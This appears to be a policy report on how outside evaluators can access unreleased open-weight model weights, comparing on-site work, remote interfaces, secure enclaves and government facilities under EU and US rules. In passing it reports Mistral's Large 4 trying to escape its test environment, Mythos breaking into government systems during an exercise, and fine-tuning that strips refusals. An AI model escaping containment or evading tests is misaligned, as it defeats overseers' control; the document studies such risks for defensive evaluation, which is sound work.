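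OpenAI's partnership with the US National Laboratories shows that a leading developer will give a government the weights of a model it otherwise keeps private. The terms are less clear. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used its models, so it kept some say over their use. It isn't public whether OpenAI can have the laboratories' copy deleted.

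Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said in Vox that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the tool. An agency will find it much harder to delete a model that its scientists use every day than one that has spent three weeks on a test machine. An open-weight developer negotiating a transfer for testing should therefore insist that nobody outside the test team can query its copy.

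### How a transfer for testing might go

No government seems to have published a procedure for receiving weights to test. A sensible one, put together from the Los Alamos delivery and the safeguards that other arrangements use, would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides sign an agreement that names the tests, the people, the machines and a deletion date.
2. The developer computes a hash of the weights, encrypts the file and sends it by courier, with the key travelling separately. Size is no obstacle, because a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a portable drive.
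3. The agency loads the file onto isolated machines and checks the hash.
4. The developer supplies the software that runs the model, its fine-tuning code and its preferred settings, because its engineers won't be able to log in and help.
5. The agency runs its tests and keeps every altered version on the same machines.
6. A security officer decides which results may leave the classified network, and the developer receives those.
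7. The agency erases or destroys the drives and confirms this in writing.

The fourth step is easy to underestimate because testers need the training recipe almost as much as the weights file. As with an enclave, the two sides could rehearse on the developer's previous model.

The seventh step is the weakest because a hash can prove that a file is unaltered but can't show how many copies exist. If somebody at the agency made a second copy in the first week, it would survive the destruction of the original drives in the fourth, and the developer would have no way to find out. An enclave on the agency's machine would make copying harder, but a government has more skill and money than anyone else to attack it physically.

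### What secret knowledge adds

Outsiders can write decent tests for most dangerous subjects from published material. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. If a fine-tuned model gives two different answers to a question about weapon design, a tester without a clearance can't tell which is right, because the correct answer is classified. Even if the model revealed the right answer, the tester wouldn't recognise it and would file the response as harmless. Only cleared specialists can grade such a test, and they have to store the grades in a secure facility.

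Governments also know things about attackers that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which step stopped a group that tried to make a nerve agent. Testers could then fine-tune the model on that step, which would tell them more about the real danger than an average over hundreds of general chemistry questions. To test hacking ability, they could build a practice network that copies the weak points of a real government system.

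Isolation helps with hacking tests for a different reason. A closed network has no route to the internet like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. But a model that evaluators have trained to hack shouldn't share a network with the testing agency's secrets, so the test machines also need to be cut off from the rest of the classified system.

Some government computers are also very large. Venado has 2,560 of the NVIDIA processors that run AI models. Even if each has only 96 gigabytes of fast memory, the smaller of the two sizes NVIDIA sells, the machine would have about 246 terabytes in total, over 100 times what the full version of Inkling needs. That is plenty for worst-case fine-tuning of every weight, which evaluators can't yet do in an enclave for the largest models. But CAISI is in a different department and would have to compete with weapons scientists for time on the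 machine. Venado's move to the classified network has already cut off several research projects that were running on it.

The case for government facilities is therefore strong for a fairly narrow set of tests. In biology, most of the added danger OpenAI found in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and connecting a browser, and neither step needs a classified network. A government that can do both through a remote interface doesn't need the weights for that work.

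### A second copy to defend

Every transfer adds people who could leak the weights. If each person again has an invented 0.1% chance of leaking them, adding 30 government testers, administrators and guards to 20 developer employees raises the total chance of a leak from about 2% to about 4.9%. Vetting should make the real increase smaller, and isolated machines remove most of the routes a remote thief would use.

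The facility is also a better target than any one developer. CAISI has agreements with five companies. If it held unreleased weights from all of them in one place, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all in one break-in. To reduce this risk, the facility could delete each model before the next arrives and keep each company's weights on separate machines.

A classified network may be less secure than it sounds. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays an Associated Press report, based on an unnamed American official, that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a testing exercise. Senator Mark Warner told a June 11 hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. Warner's account is second-hand, and finding a weakness in an exercise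 doesn't mean an enemy has used it. Still, these reports are a reason to doubt that a classified network is safe from a person or model already inside it.

### What the state might do with its copy

If the developer publishes exactly the file it transferred, a government that secretly kept its copy gains only a few weeks of private use, so a retained copy is a much smaller problem for most open-weight models than for closed ones.

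If the tests go badly and the developer withholds or retrains the model, the government's copy becomes one of very few. Any version that testers trained to be as good at hacking as possible would also be rare. So the agency has the strongest motive to keep the weights when deletion matters most, and it would also be responsible for deleting them.

Governments want to use the models they test. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that while US agencies were banned from using Anthropic's products, the White House was looking for ways around the ban so that they could use Mythos. That discussion was about openly buying a service, and nobody has accused CAISI of keeping weights for other agencies. But staff from across the government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and some of their agencies hack into computers as part of their work.

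An agency may have legitimate reasons to keep a model, such as repeating a disputed test or comparing the model with next year's version, but it doesn't need the weights for that. It could keep its questions, transcripts and the hash of the tested file, while the developer promises to store that file unchanged for a couple of years and load it again on request. If the model has been published, the developer needs to do this only for the test versions.

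### Results the developer can't read

If the tests are secret, some of the results will be too. A large company can have a few employees with clearances who read the full report, but they may be unable to explain to their chief executive why the release should wait. A small open-weight developer may have no cleared staff, in which case it would receive only a sentence saying that the government advises against publication.

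The developer can't check such a verdict for mistakes, which do happen, as with the flawed version of ProtocolQA in the gpt-oss study. The developer may also be unable to fix the model. To retrain it without the hazardous data, the developer needs to know which data were hazardous, but a list of the documents that helped most could itself be secret because it would guide a weapon-maker.

The developer and the testers can reduce this problem by agreeing, before the tests begin, that the developer will at least receive a rating for each subject on a scale both have seen, and a statement of whether the danger came from removing refusals or from further training. Neither reveals much about the secret questions. If the danger appears once refusals are removed, the knowledge is already in the model and the developer has to change its training data. If it appears only after heavy fine-tuning, the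 cause may lie partly in the testers' own data.

When a government objects to a release but keeps its reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a real danger or wanted to protect its own country's companies from a competitor.

### Which government goes first

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 agreement between the US and British institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. Two years later, the US government was deciding what Britain could see.

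On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an export control, a legal limit on what may go to foreigners. According to Anthropic, it could no longer let any foreign national use the models, inside or outside the United States, so it temporarily shut them off for all customers (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). An order on those terms would have barred British government testers and any foreign national on an American evaluator's staff.

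In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 but did test GPT-6 Astra before release.

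The policy lasted only weeks, at least in public. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. Asked how long this would last, he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

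Testing a closed model at home first makes some sense, because if the model is good at finding security flaws, each extra user adds risk until the flaws are fixed. This reasoning is weaker for an open-weight model, because publication gives it to every government at once, including hostile ones. Excluding an ally from pre-release testing then mainly delays its defenders' work until publication day. Better reasons for caution are that a copy abroad might leak or that the developer might later cancel the release, but both also apply to copies at home.

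Taking turns also takes more time than open-weight developers usually allow. If two governments each want 20 business days, testing one after the other takes eight weeks, while Inkling-Small's window was only 11 working days. The institutes can avoid this delay by testing in parallel or by having one of them start on an earlier checkpoint.

The episode also gives developers a reason not to send weights across borders when a remote interface would do. If the US government changes its position again, an American developer can close a British account within minutes, but it can't recall a copy of the weights in London. A developer that knows it can end access this quickly will be more willing to grant it.

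### Would a European or Chinese developer hand over its weights?

There seems to be no public case of a European or Chinese developer giving unreleased weights to a foreign government. European companies have less to fear from doing so than Chinese ones, and a company such as Mistral, which publishes many of its models, would lose little if an allied institute received a model's weights three weeks before release. It might still object to CAISI, because NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of the state of international AI competition. A foreign company that sends its weights there helps the US government measure how far the company is behind its American competitors.

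A Chinese developer would object more strongly for the same reason, and its own government would probably have to approve the transfer. It is just as hard to imagine Meta or OpenAI sending an unreleased open-weight model to a laboratory in Beijing. Each side would also assume that the other had kept a copy, and neither could prove otherwise as long as there is no way to verify deletion.

As with on-site visits, an institute in the developer's own country could do the testing, in this case with questions written abroad. This is realistic for public or mildly sensitive questions, but not for the secret ones that justify a government facility, because no state will give a rival its test answers about nuclear weapons.

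So foreign institutes can test only the published weights. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, after their release. Such testing comes too late to stop a release, but an institute that has its fine-tuning data, training code and machines ready beforehand could publish its first worst-case results within days, soon enough for defenders in other countries to use them.

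## What access do present laws and agreements require?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States seems to require a developer to give an outside evaluator the weights of an unreleased model. The EU's rules are the most detailed, and on some readings they require deep access. The US federal government relies on developers to volunteer access, under terms it has mostly kept secret.

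### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act exempts freely licensed open-weight models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk, so a very capable open-weight model falls under much the same rules as a closed one.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

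That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. Signatories must also judge the risks acceptable before they put the model on the market. The evaluators should get:

- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version
- activations, gradients, raw output scores and the chain of thought, where appropriate
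- the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, where appropriate
- enough time, with 20 business days given as a suitable minimum for most tests
- enough computing power, and engineering help with bugs and refusals that could make the model look weaker than it is

Fine-tuning isn't on this list, but another part of the same appendix makes it hard to avoid. Testers must be at least as able as likely misusers to get the most out of the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning as one method. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it, whereas the developer of a closed model can argue that misusers will only send prompts. For open-weight models, the rule therefore seems to call for something close to worst-case fine-tuning. Outside evaluators work under the same appendix, which suggests that they should be able to fine-tune too. A developer could still reply that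 its own staff did the fine-tuning and that outsiders only needed to test the result, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

The Code doesn't prescribe how outsiders should get access before release. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an API, on the premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights.

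An open-weight release therefore seems to satisfy this duty for the published version. If the developer also has an unpublished helpful-only version, the wording suggests outside evaluators should get access to that too.

The Code also forbids signatories to undermine outside tests by storing or analysing the prompts and answers without the evaluators' permission. For tests after release, signatories promise not to train their models on the prompts or answers without express permission. These promises help keep evaluators' questions secret, but they create no technical barrier.

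### What "appropriate" access means

The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these terms, with AL1 corresponding to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

They argue that AL1 is the minimum because, if outsiders must get the version with the fewest safeguards after release, giving it to them before release should cost about the same and add about the same risk. For AL2, they note that companies have already offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling, and that the Code requires evaluators to test safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had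 tried white-box access to a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues warn that best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply. AL1 is almost certainly not enough for an open-weight model with systemic risk, because the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and a tester who can only send prompts can't match an attacker who can retrain the model. AL2 is a more plausible minimum, although Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

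### When a signatory can skip outside evaluators

Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Since few organisations can do worst-case fine-tuning, this exception could apply quite often.

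The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on light benchmarks. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any differences in areas such as safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A company could misapply this exception to an open-weight model by using one of its closed models as the reference. The two might score the same on every benchmark, but people could remove only the open model's safeguards. The Code lists the release strategy and the ease of removing guardrails among its sources of systemic risk, so a careful signatory shouldn't treat the two as equivalent. An earlier open-weight model from the same company is a much better reference.

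Signatories also have to describe the access they gave outside evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office could therefore notice if a company gave evaluators only three days of access through an API. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary for assessing or reducing risks.

### How the Code protects the weights

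The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. This covers the pre-release window, and its security measures bear on each of the four arrangements for deep access:

- For work on site, the company must check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. The rule on outside evaluators refers to these checks, so a developer can probably insist on vetting them too.
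- For remote interfaces, a security team must review software that can reach the weights, and the company must make theft harder by methods such as limiting the rate of output. The Code gives no figure for the limit.
- For secure enclaves, the Code lists confidential computing on attested hardware as a way to protect weights in use, but only "as appropriate".
- For transfers, the company must encrypt the weights on the way and keep a register of every device and place that stores a copy.

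The signatory chooses which attackers to defend against, but these must include insiders and outside criminals. The Code describes the criminals as roughly ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good hacking infrastructure. Defending against them is close to RAND's SL3, the security level that seems sensible for most open-weight models before release. A signatory must normally report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days if its model was involved.

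The Code exempts a model from all its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for the version the developer plans to publish, because a thief could download a better model for free. But the Code compares individual versions of models, so the exemption for the original shouldn't automatically cover a copy that evaluators have trained to be good at hacking. If that copy is more capable than the best public model, the developer has to protect it even though the original is exempt.

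### The Commission's power to demand access

The Code relies on companies to choose evaluators, but the AI Act also lets the Commission test a model itself. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies when other information isn't enough. It can appoint independent experts to do this, request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and fine a company that refuses access.

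The article doesn't mention weights, though "further appropriate technical means" could probably cover a fine-tuning interface or on-site work. It's less clear whether the phrase could also cover a copy of the weights, and a company would have good security reasons to offer something else. This power also applies to companies that haven't signed the Code.

The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access and model recalls, began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recall is a serious threat to a company that runs a closed model on its own servers, but it can't undo the publication of weights. To prevent harm from an open-weight model, the Commission would have to act before release, and Article 92 doesn't state whether it may. The Act defines a provider partly as one that puts a model on the market, so a company could object to a request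 made before then.

The Commission might have a chance to request access before a model's release, because signatories must complete their risk report by then. But the AI Office would have to read the report, request access and run its tests in whatever time the developer left. If that were as short as the 11 working days between Inkling-Small's preview and its release, the Office would need to have its tests ready beforehand.

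### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. It works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
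2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

The order doesn't define "access", so either an API account or a copy of the weights would satisfy it. It requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders, but leaves the details to the framework. This section of the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval.

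The order doesn't mention open weights, but it doesn't exclude them either, since it covers models based on their hacking ability, not how they are released. But its timetable is based on a few partners getting the model before everyone else, and open-weight developers often release to everyone on the same day. Such a developer could fit the timetable by offering partners API access first. The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the US government two days and still comply. The EU's 20 business days, about 28 calendar days, are a suggested minimum.

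A White House official said in August that the agencies had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says the tests assess offensive hacking ability, so they appear not to cover biological dangers like the one OpenAI looked for in gpt-oss.

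CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers open-weight models. They can't learn this from CAISI's separate agreements with developers either, because those texts aren't public.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. All three problems are more likely with open weights, because many strong open models come from foreign companies that have little reason to volunteer.

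The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Their checks would be useful for open-weight models too, although they would give another organisation access.

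### The White House Accord, Illinois and a Senate bill

Six companies agreed to four layers of control, including outside auditors, in the White House Accord of September 29, 2026. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

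Companies that signed the AI accord agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors would check whether a company's internal controls work, which might not involve testing the model. Those controls are meant to monitor models during training and deployment. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't monitor deployment on other people's machines, so the controls would cover only training.

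Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues quote two provisions of its SB 315. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the section. Neither provision specifies what access an evaluator gets, so a developer could comply with the first by accurately describing an arrangement that gives evaluators very limited access. An annual audit could also easily miss an open-weight model that the developer finished and published between audits.

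A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require much more. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before release and hand over materials, including weights, on request. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described federal testing requirements as something Congress might consider, and there is no sign that the bill has passed since.

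The bill would let the department routinely require developers to transfer their models to a government facility. Testers could then fine-tune every weight, and open-weight developers couldn't opt out of the tests. But the bill would also put many developers' unreleased models in one department, so Congress should at least set deadlines for deleting them and let the department accept a remote interface or an enclave when a test doesn't need a copy.

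### A voluntary standard that mentions fine-tuning

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes the AEF-1 standard. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess what the evaluation covers. It also recommends that evaluators get system prompts, information about training, earlier internal test results and known vulnerabilities.

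The forum recommends fine-tuning access whenever users will be able to fine-tune the model, which is always the case with open weights. This is the clearest rule on the subject in any of these documents, and it leaves much less room for argument than "as appropriate". However, it is voluntary. Evaluators could give it some force by refusing to put their names to tests of open-weight models that don't include fine-tuning, but a developer in a hurry can usually find a less demanding evaluator or do without one.

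### The instruments compared

A dash means that the provisions described above don't settle the point.

| Instrument | Form of access | Reaches open-weight models? | Applies before release? | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (optional way to meet a binding law) | Internals and versions without safeguards, as appropriate; no set arrangement before release | Yes, if they have systemic risk | Yes | Required until publication or deletion, unless a better open model exists |
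| AI Act, Article 92 (binding) | APIs or other technical means, including source code | Yes | Unclear | – |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | "Access" for up to 30 days | Not excluded, but never mentioned | Yes | Required, with details left to an unpublished framework |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None named | – | Controls cover training, but no test before release | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (binding) | None named | Not mentioned in the audit rules | Audit is yearly, whatever the release date | – |
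| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Weights on request | Probably, above a size threshold | Yes | – |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Enough for the test, with fine-tuning if users can fine-tune | Yes | Whenever the parties adopt it | – |

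## Which arrangement suits which model and which test?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says it is still an open question which level of access suits which evaluation (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The table compares the four arrangements for an open-weight model before release. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are judgements, and the others rest on documented trials or follow from how the arrangement works.

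| | Developer's premises | Remote interface | Secure enclave | Government facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with secret questions | Yes, but the developer can read them | Yes, but the developer can read them | Yes, and they stay hidden | Yes, and they stay hidden |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Yes, of all the weights, with the developer's recipe † | Yes, mostly with adapters | Probably, if training fits on one server † | Yes, if the developer supplies its recipe † |
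| Inspection of internals | Yes | Yes, if the analysis runs on the server | Yes, at reduced speed | Yes |
| Classified tests | No † | No | Only on a classified network † | Yes |
| New copies of the weights | None | None | One encrypted copy while the enclave runs | At least one, and nobody can prove its deletion |
| Who must be trustworthy | The developer, and visitors with what they learn | The developer, and whoever holds the accounts | The chip makers, and whoever houses the machine | The government and its staff |
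| Main leak route † | An insider who can export files | A stolen account | A physical attack, or weights hidden in the results | A second copy, or a theft from the facility |
| Set-up time † | A month or more for a first visit, days for a resident team | Days if the service exists, months if not | Weeks for prompts, months for fine-tuning | Months, unless the agreement and machines are ready |
| Done with a frontier-scale model? | Visits, but no known fine-tuning by outsiders | Prompts, but no known fine-tuning of an unreleased open-weight model | Prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and inspection of the already public GLM-5.1 | o3, for use and not for testing |

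The set-up times are the least certain entries. Anthropic announced terms with METR about a month after its September pledge, and METR had already worked there, so a developer starting from nothing should expect set-up to take longer.

### Combining the arrangements

The government facility is the only arrangement that could run all four kinds of test, but it is a poor default. The developer can't recall the copy of the weights, its engineers can't help with the training, and non-profits such as METR and SecureBio probably couldn't get access. Two of the other three arrangements use the developer's machines, either on site or remotely, so evaluators can't keep their questions secret. The third, an enclave, can't yet train all the weights of a very large model.

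Evaluators can close most of these gaps by training the model in one place and testing it in another. They do the worst-case fine-tuning on the developer's cluster, where the processors and the recipe are, though the developer can read the training data there. The developer then loads the fine-tuned version into an enclave, which scores it on questions the developer never sees. The evaluators can compare log-probabilities before and after the move to check that the developer loaded the version they trained.

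Nobody seems to have tried this combination. The separate trials have already used all the technology it needs, so the obstacles are probably contracts and preparation.

Classified tests come last because they create the copy that is hardest to control. The developer would therefore send weights to a government mainly when earlier tests had found something worrying, which is also when a leak would do the most harm. The developer should accept this risk only if it is prepared to postpone publication based on the results, because otherwise the transfer adds risk and can't prevent any harm.

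The size of the model also matters, because training all the weights usually means storing four numbers for each one: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that the training method keeps. At two bytes per number, a model with 30 billion weights needs 240 gigabytes, which fits easily on one server with eight H200 GPUs. Verma and Drean have already trained all the weights of a model this size in an enclave. A model with a trillion weights needs 8 terabytes, or about eight such servers, and no one has yet built an enclave that spans several servers.

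Remote interfaces protect large models better than small ones. Capping outgoing data at 1% of the size of the weights allows 5 gigabytes for the trillion-weight model but only 150 megabytes for the smaller one, which is too little for a single pass through a large set of hacking challenges. Enclaves and locked rooms therefore suit small models, while the developer's own cluster suits very large ones.

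### How Mistral and Meta used the window

Mistral Large 4 is the closest recent example of a very large open-weight model with a planned testing period. Mistral opened a public preview through its API on October 6, 2026, and promised the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the planned date as October 27, but Mistral published the weights on October 29. That left about 17 working days for testing, three fewer than the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most tests.

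Outsiders did test the model in that time. Mistral announced that security companies, vetted partners and public authorities would get the same model with lighter moderation and extended hacking abilities. This is close to a helpful-only version and more than most outside evaluators get. In describing the arrangement, Mistral doesn't mention fine-tuning, access to internals or copies of the weights, so it looks like black-box testing with some of the safeguards off.

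Mistral's published results are mostly about defence. In its release post, Mistral quotes the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that the model detected vulnerabilities in source code about as well as other leading models. The public authorities don't seem to have published any findings. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports Mistral's statement that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models, but that doesn't establish that the agency tested this model before release.

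Mistral also reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure applies to the unmodified model. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero by fine-tuning it, and news.at reports that Mistral's licence allows users to train Large 4 further. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

The bigger weakness of the window is that the model kept changing. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral as saying at the preview that its reinforcement learning run was "still in flight". *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the October 6 version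 tested a noticeably weaker model than the one people can download. Mistral may have given testers newer checkpoints, but its account doesn't mention any.

Meta disclosed even less outside testing for Muse Glimmer, which it released on August 10, 2026, with 30 billion weights and a permissive licence. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) states that Meta gave the firm access before release for benchmarking. Artificial Analysis compares models' general abilities, so this was not a safety test. There is no public sign that anyone outside Meta tested Glimmer for dangerous abilities or fine-tuned it before release.

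Glimmer is small enough that deep testing would have been fairly easy. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100, the chip used in the Gemini trial. Meta published a *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) for its closed flagship, whose safeguards it can still change after launch, but a comparable report for Glimmer doesn't appear to be public.

### Four weeks with a trillion weights

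Suppose a developer has a nearly final model much like Mistral's Large 4 and plans to publish it in 20 working days. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Large 4 uses four of 128 experts plus one shared expert at each step, according to news.at. About 50 billion of its trillion weights are therefore active at a time.

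With this design, the model takes little compute to run for its size but is no easier to store. The design may also mislead evaluators who fine-tune with little data. If tokens spread evenly, each of the 128 experts processes about 3% of them, so a dataset of 10 million tokens gives each expert about 300,000. In practice the spread is uneven, and biology texts probably concentrate on some experts. Still, a small adapter run that fails on such a model is weaker evidence of safety than the same failure on an ordinary model.

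Before the four weeks begin, the two sides need signed contracts, vetted staff, working accounts and enclave code that both have approved. They can rehearse the setup on the developer's previous model. They should also agree in writing beforehand on which results would delay the release. The developer reserves about 64 GPUs for full fine-tuning. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs, so 64 would be under 2% of a cluster that size.

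In the first week, the evaluators record the file's hash and a set of log-probabilities. They run part of their secret question set in the enclave, on both the ordinary model and the helpful-only version, and save the remaining questions for later. Generating 4,000-token answers to 5,000 questions would take one server under six hours at 1,000 tokens a second, which is a cautious guess at its speed.

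Meanwhile, a second group works on the developer's cluster, on site or through a remote interface. It connects the helpful-only version to a browser and other tools, then trains it on one correct example from each important kind of task to check for underperformance. By Friday, the evaluators should know roughly how the model's full capabilities compare with those of the best open models.

Worst-case fine-tuning takes up the second and third weeks. If each round needs two days of training and one day of testing, the evaluators can run three rounds in each subject, with biology and hacking in parallel. They should start with adapters, because training them needs less compute and quickly reveals errors in the data, then train all the weights in the last round on the best data so far. The developer then loads the strongest versions into the enclave to test them on the secret questions.

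The hacking version needs stricter isolation than the rest. A Mistral vice president told Reuters that Large 4 tried to get out of its test environment, according to Cybernews. He said the company expected this and prevented it.

At the end of the second week, the developer and the evaluators decide whether classified tests are necessary. The tests are justified if the results so far show signs of real knowledge about nuclear weapons or a jump in hacking ability that public practice networks can't measure properly. In either case, the agency receives the weights early in the third week and has about eight working days for its tests. Otherwise, the weights stay where they are.

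The fourth week is for repeating the most important tests on the final file, correcting factual errors in the draft report and deciding whether to publish. Everyone then deletes the test versions, though the developer may keep the strongest adapter in secure storage until evaluators have reproduced its scores on the public weights. The training data need the same protection, because after publication anyone who has them can repeat the training run.

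### Where the plan would slip

The most likely problem is that the developer keeps training the "nearly final" model, as Mistral did through the third week, which makes the earlier results out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. For an open-weight model, the obvious condition is the file's hash. If the published file has a different hash from the tested one, the evaluators should report which tests they repeated on it and which they didn't.

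Evaluators can't realistically repeat everything on the final file, but they mostly need to run the third week's best recipe on it once. Two or three days should be enough for that if the developer freezes the model at the start of the fourth week. If the developer won't freeze it then, evaluators in effect have less time to test.

A bad result would cause a much longer delay. OpenAI asked METR for recommendations on gpt-oss that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. If our developer received a similar list on day 15, it would finish on day 29, nine working days after the planned release. Those recommendations were changes to the testing, and removing dangerous knowledge from the model would take longer. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out after release, but filtering means repeating much of the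 training. After a bad result in the third week, the realistic choices are therefore a delay of months, a release through an API only, or no release, all of which are difficult for a company that has already announced a date.

Smaller delays are also likely. A long training run may crash, or the lawyers may still be arguing about redactions in the first week. The classified option is unavailable if the agency has no machine ready. If time is limited, the evaluators should drop the inspection of internals first and the full-weight run second. Removing refusals and doing one round of adapter training in each subject should take priority over both.

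### Small developers and shared test sites

A company with a dozen employees and rented servers can't offer evaluators a guarded office or build a fine-tuning service. Its cheapest option is usually an enclave at its cloud provider. Many small developers also start from somebody else's public model, as Mistral did when it retrained Llama 2. Evaluators can then do most of the worst-case testing on the public base model without special security, and they need the unreleased weights only to measure what the extra training added.

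Small developers that train from scratch would gain most from a shared facility, where several developers and evaluators use the same secure machines, vetted staff and standard contracts. The Singapore Consensus doesn't propose such a facility, though it is sometimes read as supporting one. It calls for designing and building secure evaluation infrastructure, and for tests that hide the weights from evaluators and the questions from developers. It also recommends that developers test open-weight models against deliberate harmful retraining before release, which small companies would find hard to do without a shared facility.

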